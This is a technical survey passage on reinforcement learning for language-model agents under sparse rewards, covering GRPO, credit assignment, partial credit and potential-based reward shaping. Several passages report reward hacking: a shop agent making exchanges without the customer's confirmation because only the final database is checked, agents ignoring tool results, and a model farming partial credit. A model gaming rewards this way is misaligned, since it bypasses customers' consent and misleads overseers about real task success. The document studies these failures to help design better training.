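# Dense and auxiliary training signals for reinforcement learning with sparse rewards

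## How an agent learns from one reward at the end, and what can be added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by attempting it and collecting numerical rewards, without being shown the correct actions. A training algorithm then makes the choices that came before a high reward more likely. Developers now apply the method to large language models, first on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and more recently on agents that call tools, read the results and continue for dozens of turns. In both cases, the reward is usually a single number, given at the end, that indicates whether the agent solved the task.

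That number contains little information about which steps were good, and researchers have proposed many ways to supplement it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that mainly work out which steps deserve credit. Other methods add rewards for intermediate progress, use a second model to judge the steps, or train the agent on prediction tasks alongside the main task. The contribution of any of these methods depends on what training does without them.

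### An exchange at an online shop

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop to test customer-service agents. Its database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a second language model plays the customer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, walk through one of the shop's tasks, in which a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a smart thermostat from a delivered order. A competent agent does roughly this:

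1. It finds the customer's record from a name and a postcode.
2. It opens the order and checks that its status is "delivered".
3. It looks up the keyboard. The exact version the customer wants is unavailable, so the customer's second choice applies.
4. It looks up the thermostat and finds a black one that works with Google Assistant.
5. It lists both exchanges for the customer and waits for a yes.
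6. It calls the exchange tool once, with both old items, both new items and the payment card.

When the conversation ends, a verifier (a program that checks a final result) compares the database with the one correct outcome. If they match, and the agent's messages contain whatever facts the customer asked for, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The agent gets 0 whether it picks a thermostat for Amazon Alexa, exchanges the thermostat but forgets the keyboard, or never finds the customer.

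The *state* is the situation at a given moment. Here it consists of the conversation and tool results so far, plus the contents of the database, which the agent can inspect only through its tools. An *action* is what the agent does next. It can be a whole message or tool call, or a single token (a word or piece of a word), which is the level at which the training algorithms operate. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task by the policy.

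The *return* is the total reward from some step onward. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The return from step t is then r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> and so on. In a rollout of twelve actions with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 adds 0.90 to the return from the first action. With γ = 1, it adds 1 to the return from every action.

The shop's reward is an *outcome reward*, given once, at the end, for the result. It is also *sparse*, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. A *dense* reward gives information at many steps or for partial success.

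### From a reward to a change in the model

Most training of this kind uses a policy gradient. The idea is simple enough: run the task, look at how it went, and adjust the model's parameters so that the actions in good rollouts become more probable and the actions in bad ones less so. As a formula,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

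where J is the expected return, θ stands for the model's parameters, and the gradient on the right is the direction in which to move them to make action a<sub>t</sub> more likely. The weight A<sub>t</sub> sets how far to move, and which way. In the oldest version of the method the weight is just the return of the whole rollout. Trainers normally subtract a baseline from it, an estimate of what the policy would have scored anyway. This leaves the average direction of the update alone and makes it less noisy. The difference is the *advantage*: how much better an action or a rollout did than expected.

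The baseline has to come from somewhere. One common answer is a *value model*, a second network that predicts future reward from a state, but it is typically about as large as the policy and expensive to run. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper answer, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which has since become one of the most widely used algorithms for language models. GRPO runs the policy G times on the same task and compares the rollouts with each other:

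$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the exchange succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.

Some trainers leave out the division. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which also concerns customer-support agents, only subtracts the mean. The division matters most when successes are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that with right-or-wrong rewards, the full formula gives a correct rollout an advantage of √(wrong/right), so one success among 16 gets √15, or about 3.9, compared with 0.94 without the division. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that this inflation grows without limit as successes become rarer.

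### When every rollout fails

If all the rewards in a group are zero, none of them differs from the mean, so every advantage is zero. The task's rewards then contribute nothing to the update, with or without the division. If the trainer also uses a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, only that penalty still affects the update for this task.

How often this happens depends on the policy's success rate p. If the rollouts are independent, all G of them fail with probability (1−p)<sup>G</sup>.

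| Success rate of one rollout | All 16 fail | All 64 fail | Average number of 16-rollout groups up to the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 63 |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | 1.2 |

Larger groups help, but they are inefficient on hard tasks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) shows that the number of rollouts needed to keep the share of dead groups below a fixed level is inversely proportional to the success rate. At a 0.1% success rate, a group needs 693 rollouts of one task for a 50% chance of at least one success.

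Long tasks can easily have success rates this low, because small errors compound. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a chain of H steps, each of which goes right with probability ε. The rollout succeeds only if every step goes right, which happens with probability ε<sup>H</sup>. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish 12% of 20-step tasks and 1% of 44-step tasks. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so this model is pessimistic, but it is right that success rates fall as tasks get longer.

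Actual training runs waste many of their rollouts. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained two small models to call tools and found that only around 20% of the tasks produced any gradient. Many of the other tasks produced none because every rollout in the group succeeded, which makes the advantage zero just as it is when every rollout fails. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, counted only the groups with no success, and these made up more than 35% of training queries for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also compared two versions of GRPO across training checkpoints and found that a higher share of all-fail groups went with a lower relative test score (a correlation of −0.86). This is limited evidence that all-fail groups hurt training, because a worse policy both fails more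 groups and scores lower on tests.

*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) calls exploration the central problem on such tasks because the group contains no good attempt to reinforce. Some failed attempts may still be better than others. A rollout that found the right keyboard is closer to completing an exchange than one that never found the customer, but a yes-or-no reward gives both the same score. *Explorer-Zero* instead rewards the fraction of subgoals completed, so a group of failed rollouts has non-zero advantages whenever its members completed different fractions.

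### When one succeeds

Now suppose one attempt in 16 succeeds. Training now has a signal, but GRPO spreads it evenly across each rollout. Every token in the successful rollout gets an advantage of 3.9, including those for the decision to fall back on the second-choice keyboard, the customer lookup, and a needless apology. Every token in the 15 failures gets −0.26, including those in correct steps. Working out which actions caused the result is the problem of *credit assignment*, which GRPO does not address here.

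Uniform credit can still reinforce the right steps, but it needs enough rollouts for the effects of irrelevant steps to average out. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a step that all 16 rollouts share, such as the same opening lookup, receives updates that roughly cancel. Over many groups, the apology will appear in failures as often as in successes, so its updates will cancel too, while those for the keyboard decision will not.

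Learning from a single final reward gets harder as episodes get longer. Zhang puts single-answer reasoning at roughly 500 to 30,000 tokens and agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 causes the task to fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. For 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about a hundredth of that in the single-turn case. This estimate is based on how variance grows with the number of turns and is too rough to use for planning a budget.

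Adding a small reward for each useful step can fail when the negative signal from a failed outcome outweighs it. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) trained agents on τ-bench and examined necessary lookups in failed rollouts. Even with a reward of 0.3 for a lookup, the negative advantage from the failed outcome was larger, so training kept suppressing the lookups.

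### Where an added signal can enter

Even before anything is added, the original reward can allow *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward stands in for. Suppose the shop agent skips step 5 and makes the exchange without waiting for the customer to say yes. This breaks the shop's rules, but the final database is the same, so the reward is still 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their benchmark. Asking takes an extra turn and adds no reward, so training gives the agent no incentive to keep doing it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related pattern in which agents call the required tools but ignore the results. It lists checking only the final state as one of the causes.

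A sparse reward therefore does not guarantee good behaviour, and an added signal can introduce further risks. These risks depend mainly on whether the signal is added to the reward, used to divide credit, or used as an extra loss on the network, and less on where the signal comes from. For example, a trainer can either add the score from a process reward model (a model trained to score individual steps) to the reward or use it only to split the reward up, and the two uses carry different risks.

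Adding to the reward changes what training optimises. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that earned 1 point for every step a judge approved and 10 for completing the task, with no negative rewards. A rollout with 20 approved steps that fails the task scores 20, while one that completes it in 8 approved steps scores 18. GRPO would reinforce the first at the expense of the second. The developers found that comparisons within a group did depend mostly on accumulated step credit, and they switched to a reward that penalised wrong actions and unsuccessful endings.

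Added rewards are useful when the original reward gives no learning signal because they can change the objective. *StoreBench* (2026) reports that, in a simulated online business, the official reward gave no learning signal in the first four training steps. After the developers switched to a *shaping reward*, an extra reward meant to guide learning, the official reward on training batches rose from 0.22 to 0.61. They also adjusted the learning rate and the number of updates by hand during the run, so the gain cannot be attributed to the shaping reward alone. The agent's messages also drifted into an emphatic, occasionally garbled style. One class of shaping rewards, built from a *potential function* that rates how promising each state is, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

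Dividing the credit differently should leave the objective unchanged, because the final reward stays the same and only its distribution over the actions changes. Li and colleagues' method links each of the verifier's checks (right thermostat, right keyboard, exchange recorded) to the action that satisfied or violated it, and adjusts that action's advantage by a limited amount. A wrong link mostly makes learning slower or noisier, and the agent cannot earn a higher final score by accumulating approved steps. However, Li and colleagues explicitly do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because their corrections can bias the updates. When every attempt in a group fails, the method makes no correction because there is no advantage to redistribute.

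The trainer can give the model a second objective, called an *auxiliary task*, such as predicting what the order lookup will return. The trainer adds the prediction error to the training loss with some weight, leaving the reward and the credit unchanged. Because the policy and the predictor share a network, the task changes what that network represents, and it produces a gradient even from 16 failed rollouts. The agent gains no reward by predicting well, so there is no score to game in the usual sense. But a badly chosen task or too large a weight can cause interference, where the shared network gets better at predicting stock numbers and worse at exchanging keyboards.

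## Deciding whether the final reward is enough, and dividing it among the steps

The easiest ways to get more out of a final reward use the verifier the trainer already has, so they don't need a second judge. The verifier may be able to score how much of the result is right, and the trainer can divide the verifier's score unequally among the steps. Some tasks need neither method, and a trial with the untrained policy will usually show which ones.

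### What to check first

Before RL training, a trainer can first run the policy on a sample of tasks, using the group size planned for training, and count the groups in which every attempt at a task fails separately from those in which every attempt succeeds. Both kinds of group have zero advantages, but all-success groups just need harder tasks, while all-fail groups need easier tasks, a better starting policy, or a reward that scores some failures higher than others. If most groups contain both successes and failures, GRPO can already learn from the final reward, and it makes sense to try it without auxiliary rewards.

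Length is harder to judge, because the number of tokens is a poor guide. DeepSeek's R1 model learned mathematics from right-or-wrong rewards, even though its answers on the AIME 2025 competition average about 23,000 tokens, according to Zhang. The number of steps that all have to go right is more informative. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical success in the retail part of τ²-bench, a later version of the simulated shop, took five to eight tool calls. In every successful rollout, the final change to the database used order and product numbers that earlier lookups had returned.

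The shop's verifier compares database fields, so it can give partial credit for the fraction that are right. An agent that exchanges the thermostat but forgets the keyboard then earns some reward. Only 65% of Zhou and colleagues' training groups had any spread in their rewards when answers were scored right or wrong, compared with 90% when the reward was the fraction of correct fields. Fine gradations added little, since a reward with just three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the benefit. The benchmark's telecom tasks, however, had too little intermediate progress to score, and partial credit made no measurable difference there.

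Partial credit also changes the goal a little. Suppose one policy always exchanges the thermostat but never the keyboard, while another exchanges both items in 40% of attempts and neither in the rest. With half credit per item, the first policy scores 0.5 and the second 0.4, although the first never completes the full task. A trainer who uses partial credit should therefore keep measuring full success as well.

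### When the wanted behaviour hardly ever occurs

In August 2026, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters. They trained models to produce one particular film quotation, with a reward of 1 only if the output contained it exactly. The models differed widely in how often they produced it before training:

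| Unmodified model | Before training | After training with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. The researchers also made copies that had already practised the quotation, and all of these finished above 92%. Copies trained to avoid it stayed at zero.

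They then gave Qwen3-1.7B a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn the output into the quotation. This is still one score for the whole output, but it is higher for failures closer to the quotation, and the model reached nearly 50%. On the copy already trained on the quotation, the dense reward did worse than the sparse one, probably because a near miss scored almost as high as an exact match.

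The more striking result is for a problem from AIME 2025. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives 67 pairs on one line and 51 on another, with one pair in common, so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2%. When a language model awarded partial credit for five parts of the known solution, with later parts worth exponentially more, the success rate rose to 92.2%.

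Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that a dense reward can teach new behaviour, contrary to a common view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do in many attempts. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because a model that solves a problem in 5 of 128 attempts can already do it, just rarely. The copy that started with a true zero success rate on the same problem was still at zero after training with the dense reward. Its average reward had climbed to about 0.6 because it had learned to collect partial credit without solving the problem.

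The reward was also idealised, since the researchers built it by hand for one problem whose solution they knew and tested the model on that same problem. The experiment does show that partial credit can make training work where a sparse reward leaves it stalled. It does not establish a safe starting rate, because 3.5% was enough for the quotation but 3.9% was not enough for the mathematics.

### The case for leaving the reward alone

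If the policy sometimes succeeds, there are theoretical reasons to think the final reward may be enough. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares learning from one score per rollout with learning from a score for every step. It proves that the gap in the amount of data needed is at most polynomial in the horizon (the number of steps), even though the number of possible rollouts grows exponentially with the horizon.

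The proof assumes good data coverage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) explains that the result applies to offline learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed set of past rollouts, and that it requires "bounded state-action concentrability". Roughly, this means that if a candidate policy would often take a given action in a given situation, that combination must also appear reasonably often in the data. The assumption fails for tasks on which every rollout breaks down early, because an agent that never finds the customer collects no data on choosing a thermostat.

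A polynomial factor can also matter when every rollout costs money. *The Deterministic Horizon* derives that learning to check a chain of n steps takes about n/ln n times as many examples with final labels only as with step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which ignores factors of that size.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, where the trainer has a verifier or can run further rollouts, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model. Final outcomes therefore contain enough information to produce good step scores without human labels. The researchers suggest that when step-level supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in the algorithms that learn from outcomes.

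Sullivan and Koller go further in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), arguing that GRPO already scores steps. Rollouts in a group often begin with the same tokens. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the exchange succeed, and that three of those successes and one failure share an opening. GRPO trains on the opening with an advantage of 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for the failure, an average of +1.15. A process reward model that scored the opening by its own success rate, 0.75, would give it the same advantage after subtracting the group's mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore scores every shared stretch of text by the average result of the rollouts that contain it.

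They found that such overlaps are very common in practice. But the overlap has to be exact, and once a rollout diverges from all the others, the rest of it gets a single score. In a 50-turn task, most steps probably come after that point, so the hidden step scores are likely to be most useful for short answers and the first steps of long ones.

### TRACE: crediting each tool call for the progress it made

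If GRPO learns, but slowly, and the rollouts are long, the trainer can try to work out which steps deserve the credit. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for search agents, which look up documents over many turns and end with a short answer. The trainer knows the right answer and keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. Credit then comes from how much each tool result helps the frozen copy predict the answer:

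1. Cut the rollout at each tool result.
2. At each cut, give the frozen copy everything so far and compute the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens of the right answer. Call this ℓ<sub>k</sub>. It is negative, and closer to zero when the answer is easier to predict.
3. Turn it into a remaining gap, d<sub>k</sub> = −ℓ<sub>k</sub> + 0.1, and define the value of the position as V<sub>k</sub> = log(d<sub>0</sub>/d<sub>k</sub>).
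4. Credit the next tool call with the change in value, V<sub>k+1</sub> − V<sub>k</sub> = log(d<sub>k</sub>/d<sub>k+1</sub>).

A call that halves the remaining gap earns log 2, or 0.69, wherever in the rollout it comes. A useless call earns about zero. The changes add up to the total change from start to finish, so an agent cannot inflate the sum with extra calls that lead nowhere. (The same property underlies the shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged.)

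In one rollout, the correct answer was Errplane, the former name of InfluxData. The credits, in order, were +1.18, −0.12, −0.19, −0.14, +0.43, +5.44, +0.02 and 0.00. Most of the credit went to the sixth call, a reworded search whose results contained the answer. In a failed rollout, the agent had already gathered enough to answer correctly, but then searched a page for a phrase from the question and gave that phrase as its answer. That call got −4.83 and useful earlier calls kept their positive credit, whereas GRPO would have penalized them all equally.

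A search may only turn up a link, and the agent gets the useful information when it opens that link. TRACE therefore replaces each call's credit with a weighted average over that call and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the Errplane example, this raises the fourth call's credit from −0.14 to +1.51 because the decisive search came two calls later. The fourth call didn't deserve the increase, since it was one of several that got nowhere and did not prepare that search. Averaging also means the credits no longer protect exactly against padding. The final advantage of a token in a tool call is the ordinary GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times this averaged turn credit. Near the end of the rollout, the turn credit also includes a share of the final result.

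On four search benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29.5 with GRPO and 34.0 with TRACE, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 32.5 and 38.1. The score depends on how turn credit is calculated. On one of the benchmarks, GRPO scored 30.0, crediting raw changes in log-probability gave 32.4, and the log-ratio above gave 35.5. Looking too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9, worse than using no turn credit. Tao and colleagues ran each of these variants once, so the small differences mean little.

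TRACE does more than divide the final reward. When every rollout in a group fails, the GRPO advantage is zero but the turn credit is not, so the agent still learns to collect evidence. The frozen copy's predictions therefore become part of the goal. Because the copy's input includes the agent's own messages, the agent could perhaps raise the score by naming many plausible answers. In the experiments, weighting turn credit too heavily reduced accuracy. The method also needs a short reference answer, and Tao and colleagues doubt that it would carry over directly to an agent that must write a patch across several files.

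### HCAPO: judging actions in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the policy itself to look back. Their method, HCAPO, rests on an older idea: if an action becomes more probable once we know that the attempt succeeded, it probably contributed to the success. In theory, the credit should be multiplied by

$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability of the action, given the situation and the successful outcome}}{\text{probability of the action, given the situation alone}}$$

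After a rollout, HCAPO puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. This requires no new text generation and takes about 8% of training time. HCAPO divides each probability by the average over the rollout and limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. It then multiplies the discounted final reward by this ratio, normalises the result against the group, and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful rollouts it discards negative corrections, so hindsight can only increase a step's credit.

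HCAPO's weak point is its substitution in the denominator. Opening the only door in a room is highly probable with or without knowledge of the outcome, so the true ratio is about 1. But HCAPO compares this action with the others in the rollout and may give it extra credit just for being obvious. The method also helps little with failed rollouts, because their final reward is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any ratio. It therefore cannot use hindsight to identify the good steps in a failure.

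It still outperformed GRPO on two standard benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.4%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it reached 73.8%, compared with 66.1%. The agents also took fewer steps, averaging 5.8 per WebShop rollout, compared with about 7.8 for GRPO.

Tan and colleagues noticed that the model readily rated a final action, such as cleaning an object, as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the right place or opening a cupboard. When they averaged each step's hindsight value with the next step's, which passed credit back to earlier steps, ALFWorld success rose to 96.9%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was negligible, from 87.0% to 87.2%.

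### VETTA: separate values for turns and tokens

The third method brings back the value model that GRPO removed. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one network with two outputs. Before each response, one output predicts the reward still to come. The other makes the same prediction before every token in the response.

A turn's advantage is the change in predicted value across that turn, plus any reward received, plus the changes at later turns, each counting about 10% less than the one before. A token's advantage is the reward that eventually followed, minus what the network predicted just before that token. Adding the two directly would count the overall quality of the response twice, so VETTA first subtracts the response's average token advantage from each token's advantage. If a response has a turn advantage of 1.0 and three tokens with advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the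 token average is 0.2. The final credits are then 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7, which average to the turn advantage.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, centring the advantages before adding them raised the success rate from 55.0% to 72.8%. Using the token advantages alone gave a higher average task score, which counts partial success, than centring did (84.9 against 83.6), but fewer complete successes (67.4%).

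This value model keeps only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers, which cut the time spent on it by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. Success rates were also higher than with all 28 layers. The value model still has to learn from rewards, so if every attempt fails, it will correctly predict zero everywhere and give no guidance.

The table compares the three methods with GRPO and with GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same repeated state of the environment.

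| Method and test | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, four search benchmarks, 4B model | 29.5 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
| TRACE, four search benchmarks, 30B model | 32.5 | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| HCAPO, ALFWorld, 7B model | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO, WebShop, 7B model | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| VETTA, ALFWorld, 7B model | 77.6 | 90.2 | 95.5 |
| VETTA, WebShop, 7B model | 66.1 | 75.2 | 76.0 |

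All three clearly beat GRPO. Their gains over GiGPO on ALFWorld and WebShop are mostly small, and Tan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both took their GRPO and GiGPO figures for these benchmarks from earlier publications. The spread Chen and colleagues report comes from sampling one trained model three times, so it doesn't include variation between training runs. GiGPO does well on these household and shopping tasks, where agents often return to the same state, but worse than plain GRPO on search tasks, where they probably rarely do.

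Chen and colleagues also trained agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with both sparse and dense rewards. The dense reward raised GRPO's success rate from 29% to 61%, but lowered GiGPO's from 64% to 48% and VETTA's from 85% to 81%. A denser reward and a better division of credit are partly substitutes, so adding one may not help a trainer who already has the other.

### An experiment in which dividing the credit did harm

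Zhou and colleagues reached a conclusion in September 2026 that seems to contradict all of this. For each random seed, they collected one batch of rollouts by having a 14-billion-parameter model attempt eight of the retail tasks six times each. They then trained several copies of the model on that batch, changing only the reward or how they spread it over the turns. Because the copies share rollouts, none can do better through luckier exploration.

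The score is the fraction of database fields needing a change that ended up with the right value, on 19 tasks not used in training:

| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.522 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, same advantage for every turn | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, same advantage for every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial credit, placed on the turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Partial credit, placed on random turns | 0.513 |
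| Partial credit with three levels, same advantage for every turn | 0.560 |

Partial credit helped when every turn received it. Giving it only to turns that moved the database closer to the goal removed the benefit, and worked about as well as giving it to random turns. Official task success followed the same pattern. It was 0.367 for the base model, 0.403 with partial credit on every turn, and 0.340 with partial credit only on the turns that made progress.

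Zhou and colleagues call the random-turn version a *shuffled control*. It takes the credits a method has assigned and moves them to random turns, so that they remain just as concentrated but no longer indicate which turns mattered. Shuffling should ruin a method that works by finding the right turns, so if the shuffled version does equally well, the location of the credit was not what helped.

Their explanation is that the verifier gives information about too few steps. They define *verifier information density* as k/C, where k is the number of steps whose correctness the verifier exposes and C is the number of steps that success requires. Looking up a customer, an order or a thermostat doesn't change the database, and in 98% of rollouts all the measured progress came from one turn, the final exchange. With k = 1 and C between 5 and 8, the density is 0.12 to 0.20. Assigning credit by measured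 progress therefore reinforces the exchange call but not the lookups it depends on. Crediting a random turn is no worse, since that also reinforces one of the required steps.

In a small artificial task, the researchers varied the density and found that targeted credit outperformed uniform credit only once the density reached about 0.8. That threshold may not apply to real models. When they raised the density for a real model by supplying labels for correct lookups, targeted credit still did not outperform uniform credit.

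A larger follow-up supports the idea that the number of turns receiving credit matters. It used a different tool-calling model, a different benchmark and 20 seeds, and kept the total credit per rollout fixed. Compared with spreading the credit over all turns, putting it on one turn lowered success by 4.8 percentage points. Putting it on about three turns visible to the checker lowered success by 1.7 points, and spreading it over all tool calls made no clear difference. Fixing the total also answers an objection to the main experiment, where uniform credit gave every turn the full advantage and therefore more credit in total.

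The evidence that location is unimportant is weaker. In the main experiment, the uncertainty interval includes an advantage of up to 0.07 for progress turns over random ones, which is larger than the harm from concentration. A repeat on the second benchmark lowered this limit to about 0.03. Evaluation noise also limits the comparisons. Re-testing four trained models changed individual scores by as much as 0.159, so the comparisons hold only between copies tested in the same batch.

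### Why turn-level methods can still help

The experiment's main limit is that it covers a single round of training on one batch. After that, each copy would collect its own rollouts, and the comparison would no longer be clean. The experiment measures whether the first update improves the model, while the turn-level methods trained for 150 updates or more. A full run can give a very different result. Right-or-wrong rewards made the model slightly worse in Zhou and colleagues' single update, but over a full run, GRPO with such rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ALFWorld from 14.8% to 77.6%.

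The methods also differ in how they apply the credit. In Zhou and colleagues' harmful version, a turn without visible progress gets no credit. In TRACE and HCAPO, every tool call keeps the full GRPO advantage, and the turn credit is added to it. VETTA estimates an advantage for every turn. None of these three methods leaves lookups without credit. They also use information that a database check lacks. TRACE can credit a search that changes nothing in the world, because the result makes the answer easier to predict. A language model that judges turns could do something similar, though it would make its own errors.

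Two results from the turn-level methods even fit the coverage argument. HCAPO gave too little credit to early preparatory steps and improved when credit was passed back to them from later steps. TRACE did best with a moderate look-ahead, which gives the search that led to a decisive page some of the credit for it. Zhou and colleagues also found that passing credit back helped. They used the classical remedy of crediting each turn with all the progress still to come, which did about as well as covering every turn.

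The two lines of work are compatible, and it makes sense to give every turn the shared partial credit first, then add turn-level credit on top. It is still unclear why the turn-level methods work. They may find the right steps, or they may benefit from larger updates and from learning in groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. Their main experiments don't include a shuffled control, which for TRACE would mean permuting the turn credits within each rollout, leaving the GRPO advantage unchanged, and training again. If accuracy stayed near 35, the frozen model's scores for individual tool calls would be worth very little.

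## Adding rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent "drove in circles" with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

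A bonus for progress in the online shop could fail in the same way. If every successful product lookup earns a point, the agent can look up the same keyboard until it runs out of turns. The fix is to reward only changes in how promising the situation is, and to penalize losses at the same rate as gains are rewarded. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) formalized this idea as a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

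### Why a change in potential is a safe reward

A potential function Φ gives each state a number for how promising it is. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the trainer adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the task's own reward, where γ is the task's discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that the policies that are best with this extra reward are exactly the ones that are best without it. This holds for any Φ, even a badly wrong one.

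The proof is mostly addition. Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because the agent receives each state's potential on arrival and pays it back, with the same discount, on leaving. Only the two ends remain. If the final potential is zero, or if the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first term disappears and the total is −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). The policy has no influence on the state it starts from, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant and their ranking stays the same. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

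Klassen works through a small version of the bicycle problem. Four places lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. The naive bonus adds 3 for each move to the right, except the move into the goal. The potential-based bonus instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places and 9 for the goal.

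| Route | Original reward | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place right, then back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the first place | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the naive bonus, every round trip adds a point, so the best policy never finishes. The potential-based bonus gives 3 points for moving right and subtracts them when the agent moves back, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally.

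With discounting, a loop can have a non-zero shaping total, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.9, a round trip from the second place earns +2.4 and then −3.3, which comes to −0.57 after discounting the second step. But the loop also delays the later shaping rewards by two steps, so their discounted total shrinks from −3 to −2.43, assuming the potential is zero at the end. The overall total is −3 with or without the loop, so the agent gains nothing by going round.

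Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment. Roughly, if a bonus is not a difference of potentials, two routes between the same states can earn different total bonuses, and in some environments this makes the worse route earn more total reward. This result applies only when the designer assumes nothing more about the environment. With further assumptions, or with access to the learner's own estimates, other added rewards can also preserve the best policy.

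This matters for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested three ways of keeping such bonuses from changing the best policy on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. One gives the bonuses as usual and then subtracts them all at the last step. None beat the unmodified bonus. Their own method, which changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions look best, did beat it. However, it judges this from the agent's estimates of future reward, which are poor early in training.

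### Conditions that are easy to break

In a finite task, the leftover term γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) depends on where the rollout ends, which the policy can influence. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

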